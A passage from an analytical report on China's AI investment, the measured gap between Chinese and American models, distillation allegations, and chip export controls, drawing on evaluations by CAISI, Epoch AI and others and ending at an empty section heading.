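Beraja and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to find out what this money does. They combined two commercial databases of investment deals with China's company register, which records the shareholders of every firm. They traced money from 1,863 government funds to 45,419 companies, through up to four layers of ownership and 6,514 intermediate funds. This accounted for more than 90 per cent of the amount invested. For comparison, they collected 331,302 investments by private funds. They judged AI firms by how much software each produced before and after it got the money.

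Private funds cluster on the rich coast, while government funds also invest in poorer provinces where private investors are scarce. The government funds chose weaker companies. At the time of investment, privately backed firms had produced three times as much software as government-backed firms. The government-backed firms then grew faster, and their output had risen about 500 per cent by the end of 2023.

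The low starting point makes that growth rate look more impressive than it is. Suppose a government-backed firm has two products and a privately backed one has six. Growth of 500 per cent takes the first firm to 12 products, and growth of 300 per cent takes the second to 24. The privately backed firms in the study did finish with more software in total. Even so, the firms that officials chose did much better than firms with no venture money, which is evidence against the view that officials simply hand the money to friends or hopeless projects.

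The researchers also found that the government invested first in about 71 per cent of the 4,115 AI firms that had both government and private investors. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had bought shares directly than when the money had come through an intermediary, especially if the company had little software to show. The researchers infer that private investors learn something from the government's choice.

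It is less clear whether investors learn that an official has spotted a promising company or that the company has political protection and will win public contracts. The study can't separate these explanations because the funds did not choose companies at random. A company could also produce more software because a city government became its customer. The researchers acknowledge that connections and corruption may play a part, and say it is uncertain whether the returns justify the cost.

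### How does this compare with private spending?

China's technology companies invest more in AI than the state's specialised funds do. *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Alibaba alone spent 67.68 billion yuan on capital investment between April and June 2026, more than the national AI fund has for its whole life. In 2025, researchers at Renmin University expected Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the three big telecoms operators to invest 490 billion yuan in AI that year, according to China Banking News. The state owns the telecoms operators, so this figure mixes public and private money.

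American technology companies spend far more than Chinese ones. Lee cites an estimate by the investment firm Capital Group that capital spending by major US technology companies will rise from $425 billion in 2025 to $791 billion in 2026, while spending by their Chinese counterparts will rise from $57 billion to $118 billion. Other estimates of American spending in 2026 are $725 billion (Bloomberg) and $760 billion (Trivium China). The estimates probably differ because they cover different companies or dates.

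Public money is far too small to fill the gap. If the state spent the reported 2 trillion yuan evenly over five years, it would add about $60 billion a year, which Trivium China calls "peanuts". The 4 trillion yuan forecast comes to about $118 billion a year, by coincidence the same as Capital Group's estimate for the Chinese companies in 2026. The two figures cannot be added together, because the forecast probably includes many of the companies' own data centres.

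Alexandr Wang's claim to Congress that China was outspending the US on AI three to one could therefore be true only of government spending. Data centres cost less to build in China because labour, construction and components are cheaper. But Chinese companies can't freely buy the most advanced chips, whatever they are willing to pay, so some of the extra spending would not produce equivalent computing power.

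The Chinese state spends, by a rough estimate, tens of billions of dollars a year on AI. That is a large industrial policy but far short of a wartime mobilisation. The spending is evidence that China will keep building AI, because the funds run for decades and many local governments have a stake in them. It is weaker evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence, since the money is spread across chips, robots, factory software and data centres in dozens of cities. Companies such as Alibaba would also have commercial reasons to keep building AI even if Beijing spent nothing.

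### Waste and results

Some of this spending has been wasted. Wang reports that more than 500 data-centre projects were proposed in 2023 and 2024, many of them far from the western provinces where the government wanted them. Many of the finished centres have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. By the middle of 2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called this "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power".

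The chip industry also had scandals. Wuhan Hongxin, a company with local government backing, announced a 128 billion yuan chip project and collapsed before starting commercial production. In 2022 anti-corruption officials began investigating Ding Wenwu, the head of the Big Fund.

Part of the problem is that local officials and private fund managers want results sooner than the central government does. The central government may be willing to wait 20 years, but local officials move to new posts every three to five years and want something to show for their investments by then. They also often make companies spend some of the money locally. Private fund managers want their money back quickly too. More than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals have a clause that makes the company buy back the investor's shares if it misses a target, such as a date for going public. In about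 two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable, which is a good reason to avoid slow, risky research. Officials said the national venture fund would remove one of these pressures by not requiring companies to reinvest in particular places.

Chinese investors who fear a bubble also point to the closure of about 80,000 AI companies in two years. That number seems less alarming compared with the 1.4 million AI firms that Beraja and colleagues counted using a broad definition, though the two counts may define AI differently.

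Wang argues that waste and success come from the same process. About 500 electric-car ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 later closed. The survivors learned to make cars very cheaply, and in 2025 BYD sold 38 per cent more battery-electric cars than Tesla. She sees the same pattern in AI, where competition among model developers cut the price of using their models by more than 90 per cent. In February 2026 Chinese models processed more text than American ones on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

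The comparison with cars is persuasive on prices and adoption, but much less so on frontier research, because state investors can't take credit for some of the best work. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and raised its first outside money only in June 2026. State money may have helped it indirectly, for example through universities and power grids, but no guidance fund selected it as a likely success. Lee adds that public investment can pay for data centres without creating customers for them. An unused subsidised data centre adds to China's official computing capacity without improving its models.

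### Does state money bring control?

State money has now reached DeepSeek, though less than suggested by early reports that the Big Fund might lead the company's first funding round. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan himself, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The National AI Industry Investment Fund contributed 1 billion yuan, according to EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*, which relies on a report by The Information. At Jiang's valuation figure of 400 billion yuan, that would buy about a quarter of 1 per cent of the company.

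The terms of the state fund's investment reveal more than its size. Other outside investors had to join a partnership managed by Liang and were barred from selling for five years. The state fund invested directly, kept its voting rights and can sell at any time. Much larger investors did not get these privileges, but the fund has only a quarter of 1 per cent of the votes, which is too few to decide anything.

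The second round brought in more state investors. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported in October that they included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* cites company records showing that China Mobile supplied about 7.7 per cent of the money and that China Telecom also took part. The investors hold 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek through a joint vehicle, so China Mobile's indirect stake is about 1.3 per cent. Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL each put in more than China Mobile.

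None of this has visibly changed DeepSeek's direction. Liang told investors before the first round that he was pursuing AGI, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the company still put research ahead of profit and planned to keep publishing its models. But DeepSeek had a rich founder and more willing investors than it needed. A young robotics company that depends on its city's guidance fund has much less power to refuse conditions. Some funds also insist on approving each investment that the managers below them make.

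A small stake can also carry special rights. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats. The size of a state stake can therefore overstate or understate the state's influence.

Beijing can discipline a company without owning shares in it. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan and had the ride-hailing company Didi's apps removed from app stores, although private investors had built both companies. If China's leaders agreed to limit the most powerful models, they could probably make DeepSeek or Alibaba comply. They might have more trouble with local governments, which have put public money into AI companies and data centres and would lose some of it if development slowed.

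## How far behind are Chinese AI models?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. On some popular tests the two are almost level, but on tests that developers can't see in advance the gap is often larger.

### Measuring a lead in months

Testers take a score an American model has reached and find when a Chinese model first matched it. The time between the two releases is the American lead on that test. A model may be good at mathematics and poor at hacking, so testers repeat the comparison on many tests and combine the results.

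Zhipu (also called Z.ai), for example, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran it through nine tests of mathematics, science, software and hacking. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, giving a US lead of six months. On hacking alone, GLM-5.2 was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lead of four months. But on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60, so the lead on that test was more than four months.

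CAISI combines the tests using item response theory, a method from school examinations. CAISI assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's reporting scale, each additional 400 points of ability multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten.

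CAISI (2026) used this method in April to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

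### Has the gap narrowed since R1?

The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into a single index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

DeepSeek's R1 came close to the frontier in January 2025. It scored about 139 on Epoch AI's index, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded. Epoch AI scores OpenAI's o1-mini, then four months old, at 137 and the full o1, then five weeks old, at 143. In May 2025, Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind and catching up.

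The gap then widened from three points when R1 came out to nine in November 2025, according to SCSP's approximate readings of the index. It narrowed again in 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 158 on the index, five points below Anthropic's Fable 5.

The best American score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points corresponds to roughly four months. This conversion is rough. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of eight points and four months, whereas at 14 points a year, eight points would be seven months. Both can be true if the frontier was rising faster than usual, because each point then corresponds to less time.

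Tests of hacking ability also show a narrower gap. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

| Published | Tester | Chinese models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | Leading models in general | 3–6 |
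| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 overall, 4 on hacking |
| Mid-2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on hacking | 4–7 |
| October 2026 | SCSP, using Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 | About 4, converted from points |

By these figures, the gap was smaller in mid-2026 than in late 2025, but probably no smaller than just after R1's release. American companies have released stronger models since July, so the figures for Kimi K3 do not measure the gap in December.

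Most such estimates also measure the gap when it is smallest, because testers publish them when a new Chinese model comes out. The gap then grows by a month every month until the next release. If a country released a new model every six months, and each one matched the frontier of four months earlier, its gap would range from four to ten months and average seven.

### Why the estimates disagree

In July Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had overtaken Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the text ranking of Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until June. Kimi K3 also came third in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

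A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American testing centres, reported a much less flattering result. The centres gave each model 41 flaws in the software that Chrome uses to run web pages' code. The best American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 turned none. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models got to between 28 and 29, though Kimi K3 did finish the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

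These results are consistent because being pleasant to talk to and being good at hacking are different skills. Arena's votes are weak evidence of the abilities that worry governments most.

Companies also choose which results to publish. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which chose its tests in advance, found that it was eight months behind. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 on published mathematics and science questions, but on a set of abstract puzzles that developers could not download, it scored 46 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 63 per cent.

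One explanation is that DeepSeek tuned its model to the published tests, or that the test questions got into its training data. Another is that the tests had become too easy to distinguish good models from very good ones. On one set of competition problems, every model CAISI tested scored between 93 and 96 per cent. American companies have the same incentive to tune their models, so unpublished tests are the fairest comparison.

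Percentages make the gap look smaller still. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford's AI Index, published in the same month that CAISI measured a gap of eight months. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence fell from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent. A small percentage can hide a large difference. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent, so DeepSeek's model made two and a half times as many mistakes.

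Testers also limit how much text a model may process on each task, which penalises models that need a lot of it. The British and American testers stopped Kimi K3 after 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Small choices in the set-up can change a score too. GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10 per cent worse in mathematics without a prompt that Zhipu had supplied. A buyer who cares about price may see a smaller gap than CAISI does, since DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than an American model of similar ability on five of seven tests.

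The largest uncertainty is about models that the public can't use, such as Mythos Preview, which CAISI included in its July tests. GLM-5.2 trailed the publicly available Opus 4.8 by 17 percentage points at turning flaws into attacks, and trailed Mythos Preview by 36. American companies may have even better models in-house, which would make their true lead longer than the public one. Chinese companies may be holding models back too, and Anthropic thinks they are moving away from open release and keeping their best work private.

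### How much comes from distillation?

American companies say that part of China's progress is really their own. The three that Anthropic accused of distillation in February 2026 were DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and in June it added operators linked to Alibaba. SCSP's tally of the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to each company is very uneven:

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
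|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 |

These are Anthropic's own counts, and they cover different periods. SCSP also reports that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

Other evidence supports the basic charge. Helen Toner (2026), a researcher on US-China competition who was on OpenAI's board until 2023, told the Senate that there was "strong evidence" that Chinese companies were distilling American models. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, described in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train Chinese ones.

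A company that cannot openly buy access to a competitor's model can go through an intermediary that hides where the requests come from. It can then train its own model on the answers, which can include worked solutions to coding and reasoning problems. This technique, called distillation, is standard, and companies often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

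The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that distilling American models lets Chinese developers improve faster than they could alone and saves their scarce compute, because American companies' chips generate the data. Once one Chinese company has improved its model this way, others can distil that model.

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks distillation is far from the main source of Chinese progress, though he accepts that output from the best models is an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, notes that copied data can interact unpredictably with the rest of a model's training and does not always improve the result.

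The tally gives some reason to doubt that distillation explains most of the progress. DeepSeek had by far the fewest alleged exchanges, yet it had the best Chinese model that CAISI had tested by April. Zhipu, which made the best open-weight model in June, is not on the list. If Chinese labs had built their best models mainly by copying Claude, MiniMax and Alibaba should have been well ahead of both. But this is not conclusive, because DeepSeek and Zhipu could have learned from other American models or, as CNAS suggests, from Chinese models that had.

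No one has a good estimate of how much of Chinese models' ability was copied from American ones. SCSP itself says that test scores can't separate Chinese engineering from copied ability. mtslive, in *America First*, is sure that Kimi K3 borrowed something from American models, but adds that American labs have adopted techniques that Chinese ones pioneered. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, also points out that borrowing goes both ways. However, the Americans who build on Chinese open-weight models have permission.

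The accused companies have said little publicly to settle the matter. DeepSeek responded to an earlier version of the charge in its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, writing that the web pages it trained on contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately added such answers to the base model's training. That would explain some resemblance to OpenAI's models, but it does not address Anthropic's later claims about fraudulent accounts. According to SCSP, Alibaba denied a separate allegation about supplying chips.

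Some Chinese and American observers also question how the accusers have used the charge. A 2026 memo from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that Anthropic also argued for American chip controls in its February announcement. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, written after visits to most of the leading Chinese laboratories, criticises the growing habit of blaming the whole country for what three companies allegedly did.

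Better evidence of how much Chinese models depend on American help may come in 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* reports that the US government and American AI companies both tightened access to American technology in November 2026. If Chinese models keep pace anyway, they cannot have depended heavily on American help. If they fall behind, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was reduced access to American models' answers or to American chips.

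### What Chinese laboratory leaders say

The people who run Chinese AI laboratories are often more pessimistic than press coverage about catching up with the US. In January 2026, two days after Zhipu's stock market debut, its founder Tang Jie told a conference in Beijing that the gap might be widening. Lin Junyang, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years.

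They mainly blame a shortage of compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

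Executives who want more chips have a reason to stress the shortage, and companies selling a model have a reason to claim that they have nearly caught up. Zhipu said that GLM-5.2 was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI's unpublished software test did not support this. Tang's warning is more credible than Zhipu's claim, because the founder of a newly listed company gains little by telling investors that it may be falling behind. Measurements from the first half of 2026 did not support his warning either, but he gave it before the new restrictions.

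DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in a 2024 interview that the real gap was between originality and imitation, rather than the year or two people spoke of, and that China could not remain a follower for ever.

### What the gap shows about persistence

Chinese companies have stayed within about a year of the frontier since 2023, despite American chip controls and far smaller budgets. That is good evidence that they can persist and want to. Their progress also doesn't depend on one company. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model so far when CAISI tested it in November 2025, and CAISI saw "growing depth" in the industry. DeepSeek took the lead among Chinese companies in April 2026, and Zhipu and Moonshot released stronger models in June and July. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group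 of dozens in China. If one of these Chinese companies failed or lost interest, others would probably take its place.

The gap is weak evidence about what would happen if the US slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese ability into a part that comes from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the US through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and Chinese engineers' use of American models. If the US stopped, a country that was six months behind and relied on its own research could keep advancing at much the same speed, while one that was equally far behind but relied on copying would soon have little left to copy.

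China is somewhere between the two, but its record does not show where, because since 2023 Chinese laboratories have always had a better American model to learn from. Even when they knew only that such a model existed, they knew it could be built, so they have not yet had to work out the next advance themselves.

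## Where is China's AI effort heading, given its limits on chips?

Chinese laboratories have stayed near the frontier largely by using American chips. Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek all still rely mainly on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026 Washington moved to cut off much of the remaining supply. How China fares in AI until 2030 therefore depends on the chips it can make and those it can still get from abroad.

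### What an AI chip requires

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. Logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them supply the data. China is behind in all four things a country needs to make these chips: good designs, factories that can pack transistors densely, lithography machines to print the transistors, and a supply of HBM.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes up for some of its chips' weakness by connecting more of them. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. But Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, against 72 in a standard Nvidia rack, and a system due at the end of 2026 will link 8,192. Distant chips in such a large system have to share connections, so it runs well only if the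 software keeps most of the traffic between nearby chips, and Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fits about 224 million. The difference comes from lithography. The densest chips need extreme ultraviolet machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it cannot legally sell them to China. SMIC uses older machines and prints each layer in several passes, which is slower, more expensive and riskier. Epoch AI thinks China probably won't have its own extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030. SMIC can still make a lot of less advanced dies. SemiAnalysis conservatively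 estimated its advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and a third of that would be enough for millions of Huawei dies.

Memory is the tightest limit for now. China's main producer, CXMT, has only begun to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in quantity. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei has built one version of the Ascend 950 around slower memory that is easier to get in China, and keeps its scarce HBM for the other. Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* puts China one generation behind in HBM, while Epoch AI puts it two behind. The shortage is more serious than this lag. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia could have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and 11 times as much in 2028.

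### How much compute does China make?

Anthropic writes that Huawei will produce 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. These figures come from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025. McGuire took each chip's performance from the two companies' published plans and multiplied it by an assumed number of chips. Anthropic quoted the results of a scenario deliberately generous to China, in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In McGuire's median case, Huawei makes half as many chips, and Huawei's total is under 3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027.

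Epoch AI reached almost the same figure for 2026 with a different method. It estimated how many chips Huawei could equip with memory and converted them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same arithmetic speed. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million, so Huawei's output is just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. But only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The rest use slower memory, or foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

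Anthropic's other figure is harder to assess. Anthropic says that the US would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls, and attributes this to "one study" without giving the author or the assumptions. The 4 per cent figure would mean a 25-fold advantage, but the two figures seem to measure different things. The 11-fold figure covers all the compute each side can use, probably including chips from earlier years, while the 4 per cent compares one year's output at two companies.

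The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, gives a range that shows how much depends on policy:

| Source | What it compares | Main assumption | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, generous case | Nvidia and Huawei, 2026 output | Huawei makes 2 million chips | About 25 times |
| McGuire, generous case | Nvidia and Huawei, 2027 output | Huawei makes 4 million chips | About 50 times |
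| Epoch AI | Nvidia and Huawei, 2026 output | Huawei makes 1.5 million chips, many with foreign or slower memory | About 25 times |
| Institute for Progress | US and China, compute made in 2026 | No exports to China and no smuggling | 21–49 times |
| Institute for Progress | US and China, compute made in 2026 | Unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 | 1.2–6.7 times |
| Study cited by Anthropic | US and Chinese AI sectors, usable compute | Tighter American controls | About 11 times |

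All of these figures compare theoretical speeds. In practice Huawei's chips probably do worse because of their software. But they compare better on memory bandwidth, which often matters more than arithmetic speed when a company runs a finished model. Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would be 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028. Both countries also have other chip designers, including Google and Amazon in the United States.

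China is less far behind in installed chips than in new ones. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling imply that China had about 2 million of the world's roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 9 per cent. But Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone is about equal to that world total. If most of these chips go to American companies, China's share will fall quickly even as its own production grows.

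### Ways round the shortage

Chinese companies could buy some American chips legally, though the rules kept changing. In October 2022 Washington banned the sale of chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 or better, and Nvidia designed weaker ones for China, including the H20. Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence and allowed them again in July. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. The Institute for Progress estimated that the resulting rule could permit up to a million chips, about four times what China could make itself that year. Licences reportedly limited each customer to 75,000, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*

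Beijing then restricted imports of the H20 after Washington had allowed them, and in 2026 H200 shipments stalled while the government promoted domestic chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, citing the *Financial Times*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. In November, after Huang had resigned, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the H200, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

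McGuire thinks China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips. That fits the later offer of the H200, but it does not explain why Beijing was slow to accept it. Officials may also have wanted to guarantee customers for Huawei, which was less risky while Chinese companies could still get better chips in other ways.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on indictments and press investigations of chips that went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, and the other on the number of dealers in China and how much each sold. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion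 worth of servers. The public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The combined estimate is higher because Epoch AI assumes that most smuggling goes undetected, but nobody knows how much does.

Chinese companies could also legally rent chips abroad, because American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Institute for Progress estimates that compute rented abroad makes up 23 per cent of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32 per cent by 2027 (cited in Garcia Herrero, 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). The share probably understates the importance of rented compute, because foreign data centres had newer chips than Chinese companies could easily get at home.

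The November 2026 rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from getting round the existing restrictions through third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. They also need one to sell such chips in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

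The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Garcia Herrero says this is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on Bloomberg, reports that lenders have slowed four loans worth $7.8 billion to data centres in Asia. These are early reactions. The rule requires licences rather than banning the trade outright, so its effect will depend on how many licences Washington grants and how well it can identify a data centre's customers.

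Chinese laboratories can also train models more efficiently. McGuire reports that the compute used to train a frontier model has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018, which allows a rough estimate of how much this efficiency helps. At that rate, a country that can put only 1/k as much compute into its best model is log k ÷ log 4.2 years behind. An elevenfold disadvantage would mean a delay of about 20 months, within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. But testers in 2026 mostly found gaps of four to eight months, which correspond to only a 1.6- to 2.6-fold disadvantage.

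Chinese models are thus much better than the country's total compute would suggest. Efficient methods are one reason, and distillation is probably another. A company can also put a large share of its chips into one training run, which leaves fewer for experiments and for serving customers. A shortage of total compute affects those activities most. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models in 2025 while the US kept a large advantage in total compute. The US kept that advantage, but China did not catch up.

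More efficient methods cannot permanently close the gap if both sides can use them. American laboratories read Chinese papers and can use the same methods on more chips. A more efficient method would favour China only if American companies could not copy it, or if it made extra compute much less useful.

### Do the controls slow China or harden its resolve?

China launched the Big Fund in 2014 and Made in China 2025 in 2015, before the US began to restrict China's access to chipmaking machines and Huawei's access to American technology in 2019. These dates are evidence against the strong version of critics' claim that the US controls push China to build an industry it would otherwise have neglected. Anthropic uses this history to argue that the controls did not create China's drive for self-reliance.

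But American controls did give Chinese chipmakers customers. A Chinese company that could freely buy Nvidia chips had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software. Forkast cites a projection by Bernstein Research that Chinese suppliers' share of the market will rise from 17 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2027. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Having more customers also helps Huawei improve its products. Epoch AI expects Chinese laboratories that use Huawei's chips to find faults in its software, which Huawei can then fix. Beijing has also pushed companies towards Chinese chips by discouraging them from buying Nvidia's, so American controls are only partly responsible for the shift.

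The controls have also held Huawei back. The logic dies in the Ascend 950 are about 40 per cent smaller than those in its predecessor, the 910C, many of which came from TSMC. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, and SMIC's process produces too many defects. McGuire points out that the new chip is less powerful on paper than the old one. Leading chip companies rarely release a chip weaker than its predecessor, and Huawei most likely did so because it lost access to TSMC.

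The controls on chips protect Huawei from American competition in China, but the controls on machines and memory stop it from fully supplying that market. People who want to sell American chips to China hope to take away Huawei's customers. Beijing's treatment of the H20 suggests that this would only partly work, because the government can reserve some of the market for domestic chips whatever Washington allows. Chinese laboratories, however, would benefit immediately. McGuire estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

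Nvidia disputes this picture of a struggling Chinese industry. A spokesperson told The Wire China that China's ability to make competitive AI systems at scale was "a fact", and cited leading Chinese models that run well on domestic hardware. But models can run well on Huawei chips even if there are too few of those chips to meet demand. The controls also have costs for the US. ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, estimates that if the American and Chinese chip industries separated completely, American companies would cut their semiconductor research spending by about 24 per cent, or $14 billion. The present rules fall far short of complete separation, and Nvidia's output has kept growing without the Chinese market.

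### Electricity, engineers and money

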